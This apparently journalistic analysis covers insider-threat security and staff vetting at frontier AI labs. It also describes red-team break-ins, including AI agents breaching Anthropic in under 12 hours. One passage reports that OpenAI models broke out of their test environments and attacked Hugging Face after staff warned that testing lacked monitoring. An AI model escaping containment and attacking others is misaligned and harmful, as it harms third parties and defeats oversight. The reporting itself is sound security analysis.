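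Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in "Lock Down the Labs", an essay from the same month in his series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that labs did almost no background checks, barely compartmentalized information, and let thousands of people see their most important secrets. He also noted that Google DeepMind's own safety framework rated its security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

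These accounts are compatible if the labs started with very little security. Stricter screening of applicants also doesn't protect an employee's laptop in a café.

OpenAI has since described "dedicated threat intelligence and insider-risk programs" in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. According to an OpenAI job advert, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, the engineer writes and tunes rules that detect abuse of access and theft of intellectual property, and supplies evidence to investigators, lawyers and the personnel department. An advert is fairly good evidence that a job exists, because a misleading one would attract the wrong applicants, but it doesn't show how many thieves the team catches. OpenAI has also dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, according to a report by The Information relayed in Zafar's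 *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. OpenAI confirmed changes to the team, but outsiders can't tell whether they strengthened or weakened it.

### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The fullest criticism of OpenAI's internal controls comes from a November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, some of them with top executives and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

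They mostly complained about how much an ordinary employee could see. Besides the shared code repository, OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and nobody consistently checked the changes.

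In 2023 Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". It set out his concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after the GPT-4 break-in, he shared it with some board members.

A second investigation, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), found a similar dispute about AI models. It cites messages in which two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The employees say executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to meet release dates, and added no new protections. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and others. The dispute is the most direct public evidence of OpenAI executives choosing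 speed over security, though it was not about spies.

Reporters' sources are a skewed sample, since people who think security is fine rarely contact journalists. Former staff may also not know what has changed since they left. But OpenAI's replies are consistent with much of what these sources say. The company says it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly, which doesn't contradict claims that it failed to do so in the past. It attributes its stronger approach to Dane Stuckey, who became chief information security officer in October 2024.

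In August 2026, the senior executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* seems to describe the same effort, but says OpenAI only asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. A permanent transfer would be a much larger investment in security than a few weeks of repairs, which would leave the old priorities in place.

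### How far one employee's access reaches

Three break-ins provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of management. Each one also tested how well the lab's compartments worked.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder | An unnamed outsider | Three researchers at Hacktron AI | AI agents run by the start-up Cathedral |
| Time taken | Not public | Under 72 hours | Under 12 hours |
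| What they reached | Slack discussions, including details about GPT-4 | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and the shared code repository | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages |
| Limits, according to the company | Only channels open to all staff | "Limited reads" of code changes and file information | No source code, weights or customers' chats with Claude |

Hacktron's researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), and OpenAI paid them a $6,500 reward. The operation's cost and duration match RAND's OC2 category, the professional opportunist. However, the researchers had an unusual advantage, a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for qualified security professionals, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

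The researchers could use the employees' accounts to read files in the repository and propose changes to them. To prove they had got in, they suggested one harmless edit to a documentation file, which nobody accepted. They say they stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data, so the test doesn't show how much a hostile intruder could have copied.

The two sides also disagree about what was there to copy. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository contains the company's algorithmic secrets, but OpenAI told Reuters that it contains no critical details of the models. Both agree that the weights are probably or certainly elsewhere. A state that wanted training techniques would care more about the disputed algorithmic secrets than about the weights.

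Cathedral got into Anthropic through ordinary sales and personnel software from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers had already failed for a few days before the agents took over, so the 12 hours slightly understate the effort. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day and informed federal officials. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did, which Anthropic's reward programme requires. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

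Both companies have something to gain from their versions. Cathedral sells AI security to the government and businesses, so an alarming report is good advertising, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The closest to a neutral reviewer is Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who examined the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and Anthropic could have done much better.

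Details of salaries and job offers would be very useful to a foreign intelligence recruiter, though they may look unimportant beside model weights. They help to show who earns less than their colleagues and who is considering a move. Jun Wei Yeo had to advertise fake jobs to find such people.

Infobae argues that each lab is in effect two companies, one that builds models behind strong defences and one that handles payroll, sales and meetings with the same software as other businesses. This distinction fits the Anthropic break-in well but fits Hacktron's badly, because OpenAI's code repository belongs to the company that builds the models. The strong defences also didn't repel Hacktron, which chose to stop.

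Outsiders can also gain access through a lab's contractors. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release, and the group reached it on the day the limited release began. Using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but a lab that vets only its own employees would leave this route open.

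### Published commitments on insiders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of its models. In a 2025 version, Anthropic promised to protect the weights of its more dangerous models against most attackers, including its own employees. For employees, though, the promise covered only "basic insider risk", which corresponds to the lone thief in RAND's level 3. It excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state, such as anyone a foreign service had recruited or blackmailed.

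Even that promise may have been too ambitious. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the policy also covered corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has one section for recommendations to the whole industry and another for the company's own Frontier Safety Roadmap. A summary, *responsible scaling policy v3*, explains that Anthropic thinks it may be unable to meet the higher security standards alone. The company now publishes goals and reports on its progress towards them instead of making hard commitments. This is more candid than promising to meet standards it may not be able to reach, but it also reduces the consequences for the company if it falls short.

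In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to be moving towards an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. It would keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human employees and AI models. The goal doesn't exclude insiders recruited by states. Anthropic also aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027.

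Anthropic has removed some details from the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full text to every full-time employee. A state that recruited one of them could therefore read the removed details. Sharing the full text also lets employees notice if the company breaks its promises. That benefit may justify the risk of sharing the general goals, but probably not the details of current defences.

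OpenAI's public commitments say less about employees. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, promises extra security for the most dangerous models even if the company never releases them, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced another security sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral, the firm that broke into Anthropic, will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. It also plans to quadruple the rewards it pays outsiders for critical findings. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described how the company isolates models during training and monitors every internal use in which a model has tools. These measures are meant to control AI models, but they might also help catch an insider, since investigators in the Alfozan case relied partly on what he had asked an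 internal AI tool.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading labs are at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale for model weights. The companion scale for insights, which has more to say about staff, gives a patchier result:

| Measure | RAND level | Publicly known practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training about approaches | ISL2 | OpenAI, with similar warnings at Anthropic and Google |
| Screening of new hires | ISL3 | Google and OpenAI reportedly tightened it in 2024 |
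| Monitoring of staff behaviour | ISL3 | A team at OpenAI; plans for broader monitoring at Anthropic; software at Google that missed Linwei Ding's uploads |
| Strict compartments | ISL3 | Restricted projects at OpenAI, alongside a widely shared repository |
| Travel approval and relationship reporting | ISL4 | None known |
| Government clearance or an equivalent | ISL5 | None known |

A lab might have private rules that would fill some of these gaps. Weights can also be much better protected than everything else. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic has adopted at least one level 4 measure: its systems run only approved programs. It also limits how fast data can leave those systems, but it does so only through the network, and level 4 requires a limit built into the hardware. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, which gives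 the security team time to notice, but copying a training recipe a few pages long would take less than a second.

### Speed against security

Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher who thinks AI leaders would lose too much by putting security before speed, blames competition. As Aschenbrenner explains in his essay, a single lab could lose its place in the race if security slowed its research by 10%, even if the country would be better off with every lab accepting the delay. He argues that America is clearly better off keeping 90% of its speed as an advantage over China than having every discovery stolen and keeping no advantage.

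One lab may see little point in improving its security alone. Suppose three labs know the same technique, and each has an independent 50% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is 87.5%. If one lab cuts its own chance to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 77.5%, and that lab bears the whole cost. If all three cut theirs to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 27%.

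Aschenbrenner's comparison of 90% with nothing is too simple, though, because security reduces leaks without ending them. Suppose a leak would wipe out a lab's advantage, and controls slow the lab enough to reduce that advantage by 10%. If the controls cut the chance of a leak from 50% to 30%, the lab's expected advantage rises from 50% to 63% (0.9 × 0.7). If they cut it from 20% to 15%, the expected advantage falls from 80% to 76.5%. So the case for controls that slow a lab down depends on how likely leaks are and how well the controls work, and nobody outside the labs knows either.

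Some people reply that a lab can stay ahead of thieves because many techniques go out of date within months. Aschenbrenner answers that China may be able to build far larger computing clusters, so equal knowledge could be enough for it to win. He adds that a lead of one or two months would leave no time for caution about safety. Speed is also a much weaker defence against an agent who remains at the lab for years.

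OpenAI rejects the charge that it neglects security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called it one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said its recent actions "show that program doing its job". In its November post on AI risk, OpenAI said its new requirements slow the release of models, and that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time. Those delays show that OpenAI will sometimes give up speed to make models behave safely, but not that it would do the same to guard against its own staff.

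The timing also supports the critics. Employees had been complaining for years, but OpenAI moved engineers to security in August, the month after the Hacktron and Hugging Face incidents. It seems to have acted out of embarrassment over those incidents.

Anthropic is at least trying to measure how much productivity it would lose by isolating its research. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototype isolated research environments and was running work in them. Its October update gave no figure for the loss. If the loss turned out to be 3% rather than 30%, competition would be a much weaker excuse for not isolating research.

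Labs can make many security improvements without slowing research. After Hacktron's report, OpenAI narrowed what its forum's login tokens could do, which is very unlikely to have slowed anyone's research. Aschenbrenner thinks only a few dozen people at a lab need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so a lab could restrict those details without hindering most researchers. He points to trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could give away the essentials in an hour's conversation.

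### What outsiders would need to see

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. Knowing which controls a lab has wouldn't settle the question, because Google had an impressive list of them when Ding began copying files.

Test results would be more useful, provided that labs publish the number of attempts. If testers posing as insiders tried 20 times to take a marked file and the lab stopped every attempt, the testers' true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Labs could also publish how many people can open their most sensitive repositories and how long old permissions last after someone changes jobs, neither of which would help an attacker much.

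The testers need some independence as well. Cathedral now works with OpenAI, so its public praise for the company's example is weaker evidence than its findings would be. Anthropic has a better arrangement for its risk reports. It says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company has also committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information. These evaluators would be insiders too, and a state might find them easier to recruit than the staff, so they would need the same checks as anyone else with that access.

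Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that labs send their insider-threat indicators to regulators in confidence. A regulator could then compare labs and ask why one never seems to detect any threats. It could also run the same anonymous survey of security concerns at every lab each year, which would show whether hundreds of colleagues shared the concerns of Reuters' five sources or whether those sources were unusual.

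## Nationality, employment law and government help with vetting

Many of the people who build American AI models are not American, so proposals for stricter vetting lead to arguments about nationality. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of Chinese spies in the labs at 90%. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports that he called for stricter staff checks in a podcast interview and pointed to the rules that bind companies such as SpaceX. He admitted that he was no expert on security procedures and did not propose particular checks.

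Coxon rejected stereotyping by nationality and said he did not want a witch hunt. But he predicted that the United States would probably ban Chinese nationals from this work, which he found a little sad because they are his friends. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* says he advocated potentially restrictive hiring rules, while Infobae reports the ban only as a forecast. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the spying claim irresponsible, and World Journal's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon offered no evidence for it.

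### How many researchers come from abroad

The labs don't publish the nationalities of their staff, so the available figures describe AI researchers in general.

| Group | Figure | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI researchers based in the US, July 2023 | About 70% were born or educated abroad | Just Security, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences | 38% took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier | Just Security, from the think tank MacroPolo |
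| AI researchers educated in China | 72% now work at US institutions | Just Security |
| Top AI researchers working in the US, year not given | 38% from China and 37% American, compared with 27% and 31% three years earlier | Antena 3, from MacroPolo |

Just Security and Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* both cite a 38% figure from the same think tank but apply it to different groups, which suggests that one of them has mislabelled it. Antena 3 also treats it as the share of lab employees who are Chinese. The figure doesn't measure that, since someone who took a first degree in Beijing may have been a US citizen for 20 years. The figures do show that a ban on Chinese nationals would affect far more people in AI than in most industries, but they don't show how many.

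### The case for restricting by nationality

In January 2026, eleven US senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to bar Chinese citizens from the department's 17 national laboratories, which do nuclear, energy and AI research. About 3,200 Chinese nationals had received clearance to work there in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, the senators argued that Chinese law requires every citizen to support the country's intelligence work, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that it increasingly hides individuals' ties to the Communist Party. They concluded that the department could not vet so many people properly.

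The most persuasive part of this argument is coercion. Vetting examines a person's past, but a researcher with a clean record and no wish to spy can still be pressured later through threats to a parent in Shanghai. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) says that Chinese citizens face imprisonment under a 2017 law if they refuse their government's requests. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. With a rule based on nationality, an employer doesn't have to predict who would give in to such pressure, and a candidate can't get around the rule by hiding a bank account.

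Defence companies also show that an industry can work under such limits. Under ITAR, the American arms-export rules, the government's policy is to deny licences that would let Chinese nationals see controlled military data. Contractors have operated under these rules for decades, although they have never depended on Chinese researchers as much as AI labs do.

### The case for judging individuals

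Lyons accepts most of the senators' premises but does not want to treat Chinese people as the enemy. He told the committee that Chinese nationals are often the system's first victims, through legal compulsion, family pressure and exit bans. He proposes that researchers under pressure should be able to report it and receive protection, possibly including immigration benefits, instead of prosecution. Researchers who expect to lose their jobs for being Chinese have little reason to report that pressure.

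Nationality is also a poor guide to whether a state can coerce someone by threatening their family, property or future. Some American citizens have parents in China, for example. The Pentagon's espionage database also lists 209 American citizens who spied or tried to.

Even if nationality did help predict who would spy, a ban would be a crude way to use it. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are Chinese nationals, and that one in 500 Chinese nationals is a spy, compared with one in 2,000 of everyone else. These invented rates make the Chinese nationals four times as likely to be spies. The lab would have four spies on average, two in each group. Replacing all the Chinese nationals with other people would reduce the average to 2.5, and about 998 innocent people would lose their jobs. A state that expected the ban would also put more effort into recruiting people of other nationalities.

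A narrower ban is easier to defend. If 50 employees can move model weights and ten of them are Chinese nationals, the same rates give a 3.9% chance that at least one of the 50 is a spy. Replacing the ten would reduce that chance to 2.5%. Under a two-person rule, a state would need two recruits, and the chance that it has them is under 0.1% if the recruitments are independent. The rule also wouldn't exclude anybody.

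Excluding researchers by nationality may also strengthen the rival it is meant to hold back. Just Security notes that China recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, including leading scientists with no previous ties to the country. A researcher turned away by an American lab can legally take their skills elsewhere, and a state that wants algorithmic insights may find it cheaper to hire that person than to run a spy. It is unknown how many would go to China rather than to Europe or an American university.

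### The China Initiative

The closest thing to a test of a China-focused policy is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade-secret theft. By December 2021 the department had prosecuted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases under the initiative, according to an MIT Technology Review analysis cited by The Daily Northwestern (2025). About three-quarters of the cases had not produced a conviction, but that figure includes many cases that were still open.

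Prosecutors alleged economic espionage in only 20% of the China Initiative cases, and claimed in just three that anyone had handed secrets to Chinese agents, according to the South China Morning Post. Gorski and Toomey (2021) object that many of the other cases charged academics with making false statements to the government. The Justice Department replied that there was no definition of a China Initiative case and pointed to what it considered significant successes.

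The department's record against academics was especially weak. By September 2021 it had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions and convicted four, according to its own statistics in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that the government gave no evidence of economic espionage in any of those four cases. Yet the FBI's director had told Congress that April that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic-espionage cases linked to the Chinese government. Most investigations never become public, so the threat may have been as large as the director thought. But the prosecutions are poor evidence that investigators could distinguish spies from professors who had made mistakes on forms.

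The department dropped the programme's name in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who reviewed the programme, believed that genuine security concerns had driven its work. But according to ASEE Prism (2022), he thought it had helped create a harmful perception that prosecutors held people with ties to China to a different standard.

### Did it drive scientists away?

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, so it overlapped with the programme's last months. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from the university's centre on China's economy, gives these results:

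- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 61% had considered leaving the United States.
- 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

People who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to answer the survey, and considering a move is much easier than making one. Xie and colleagues therefore also used the affiliations on scientific papers to track actual departures among researchers with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of them who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

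According to the Stanford summary, departures increased by 75% after the initiative began, but some of that increase would have happened anyway. If the 75% covers 2018 to 2021, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had been growing by roughly 6.6% a year until then. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, some 800 fewer than did. The initiative can't explain all 800 extra departures, because the period also included the pandemic, a rise in anti-Asian violence and growing Chinese research budgets. The study doesn't compare these departures with those of other immigrant scientists to isolate the initiative's effect.

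Investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, seem to have had a similar effect on people who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their papers had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said their research had suffered.

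AI labs pay far more than universities and have commercial secrets that a professor working on open research does not, but one finding bears directly on how a lab might vet people. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% cited fear of legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. Lab staff with the same fear would be slow to report their foreign contacts.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

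American law already restricts what some foreign employees may see. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore need a licence to show a controlled design to a Chinese colleague.

Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons under these rules. The law would not have kept technology from Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, because he is a permanent resident.

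Companies manage this with a technology control plan, a set of written rules on who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. If the plan works, most employees never have access to anything that needs a licence.

AI models make such a plan harder to write, because a model's answer can be controlled information, for example when the lab tests whether the model can help design a weapon. The lab can't always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules or the stricter arms rules. Just Security suggests that labs may have to keep Chinese nationals away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the models for other work.

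When a role requires controlled technology, the lab has to apply for a licence for each foreign employee and keep them away from the work until the licence is granted. Exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

#### The "substantive contacts" test

Under one section of the arms rules, nationality alone does not prohibit access to defence articles. A company may permit certain transfers if an employee has a clearance from the host government, or if the company has screened the employee for substantive contacts with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might divert technology.

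The section covers foreign companies that receive American defence technology, so it does not by itself authorise a California lab to do anything, but Just Security recommends it as a model for the labs' own vetting.

A test based on foreign contacts can be fairer than a nationality ban, but it isn't neutral. An engineer who phones their parents in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. If a lab counts contacts mechanically, it will flag most of the people a ban would exclude. The test improves on the ban only if a reviewer considers the nature of each contact.

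### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that staff with green cards were exempt. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

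Foreign researchers lost access to Anthropic models they had helped build because of a dispute about outside users, and the government did not accuse any employee of wrongdoing. Another company had reported a way around the models' safeguards, and Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said it had seen evidence only of a narrow flaw that exposed minor software vulnerabilities.

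Lawyers questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) whether the department had followed the legally required notice process and whether other developers should expect similar letters from it.

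The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, explicitly including deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported, and Bove (2026) confirmed on July 1 that Anthropic had restored access worldwide. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. None of these accounts mentions vetting individual employees as a condition.

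The foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 for only two weeks, but the episode frightened the rest of the industry. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from the most advanced models, and companies had talked them out of putting the idea in an executive order, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. After the letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told staff the company had argued forcefully for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). The withdrawal covered only those two models, so the department could send a similar letter about the next one.

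### What an employer may refuse

Two federal laws limit a lab's ability to exclude Chinese nationals on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except in jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or executive order. Most jobs at an AI lab do not require one. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids discrimination by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it.

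People on temporary work visas have less protection because the citizenship rule doesn't cover them, although Title VII does and other federal and state laws may. Turning away every visa holder would put a lab in a different legal position from turning away only Chinese visa holders.

These laws complicate Coxon's comparison with SpaceX, because even a rocket company can get into legal trouble by restricting more people than export rules require. Those rules let it hire refugees and permanent residents without a licence. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to consider refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export law forbade hiring them. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before any court had decided whether SpaceX broke the law.

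The June 12 letter gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep some foreign staff away from two models until the government withdrew the letter. A lab acting without government instruction takes less legal risk if it asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about travel, payments and contacts, whatever their nationality, and records why an answer mattered.

### Lyons and the right to see the report

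Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers and get written permission, and the person may ask for a copy of the report.

Lyons told the senators that this in effect prevents companies from checking whether a foreign government owns, controls or influences an employee. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." He asked Congress to override the California law and give companies, particularly those in technology, federal authority to run such checks.

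Giving a candidate a copy of a background report that mentions a suspicious payment would show a real spy what the lab has found, and perhaps how it found it. But the law does not forbid the check, and asking for permission reveals only that an employer with valuable secrets looks into people's backgrounds, which candidates should expect. California also waives the notice and permission requirements when an employer already suspects wrongdoing, so the law mainly hinders routine screening.

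Letting candidates see the report protects honest people from mistakes. Chinese names are easy to confuse when a search firm writes them in the Latin alphabet, and a candidate may be the only person who knows that the Wei Zhang on a military university's staff list is somebody else. When spies are rare, nearly everyone a check flags is innocent, so errors like this would make up a large part of a secret system's results. The US government generally gives people it refuses a clearance an explanation and a chance to reply, as far as national security allows, but Lyons's proposal could leave a private company's applicants with less.

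Just Security responds to Lyons with a narrower proposal. Congress could override only the procedures that cause the difficulty, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. Alternatively, the government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the intelligence to itself and send the lab a recommendation. The second option would protect sources better, but the employee would have even less information with which to contest the recommendation, because the lab wouldn't know the reason for it. This option would need an independent reviewer who can see the file and overturn the recommendation.

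### Washington's offer to help

A lab can ask for references and search court records, but governments can sometimes look up things it can't, such as whether an applicant's former supervisor works for Chinese intelligence. In early June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", shared threat intelligence, joint attack exercises and better protection for data centres.

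The offer is four words long and doesn't specify which employees the government would check, which databases it would search, what it would tell the lab or how someone could appeal. The word "may" leaves agencies free to provide no vetting help. They had 120 days, until early October, to develop the partnerships. That part of the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the results, so a vetting arrangement could exist without outsiders knowing.

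Labs also have reasons to hesitate about accepting government help. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The State of AI, citing TIME, reports that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. A company treated this way might not want the government to have a say in which of its researchers may work. The advice would be safer if it were non-binding and came from an agency that doesn't buy AI models.

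Congress has paid more attention to exports than to vetting. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills, described in The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The bills would require annual reports on China's AI and a review of how blacklisted companies' American affiliates obtain controlled products, double the time limit for export cases to ten years, and let the Commerce Department's export bureau hire up to 25 outside specialists. None of them would help a lab vet an employee, although more specialists might shorten the wait for licences. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau clear authority over remote use of controlled technology. The June letter was based on the assumption that the bureau already had this authority.

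According to ClearanceJobs, a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an AI security playbook, written in consultation with AI developers, that covers insider threats, personnel vetting and clearance decisions. The playbook could help labs decide which vetting questions to ask, but it would not give them access to government records or protect them from a discrimination claim if they asked the questions badly.

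### How Britain divides the work

The British government gives companies plenty of advice on vetting but does little of it for them. NPSA publishes guidance on screening and insider risk that any business can use. Government security vetting requires a sponsor and is for people whose work involves government secrets or sensitive sites. A private lab can't order it for a researcher who works only on commercial models, so British labs face much the same gap as American ones.

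For some foreign researchers, though, the British government does the check itself. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, citizens of most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they come to do advanced study or research in certain sensitive subjects, including parts of AI. Citizens of the European Union, the United States and several other allies are exempt. The university or employer learns the result without having to investigate the applicant.

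The scheme uses nationality to decide who must apply and individual circumstances to decide who gets in. That is a workable compromise between the senators' position and Just Security's, and it spares the employer a judgement that it lacks the security intelligence and legal protection to make. But it exempts whole countries, and it checks people before they start the job. Most known insiders turned against their employers after they had started work, so a certificate issued in a researcher's first year is a poor guide to what may happen in the fifth.
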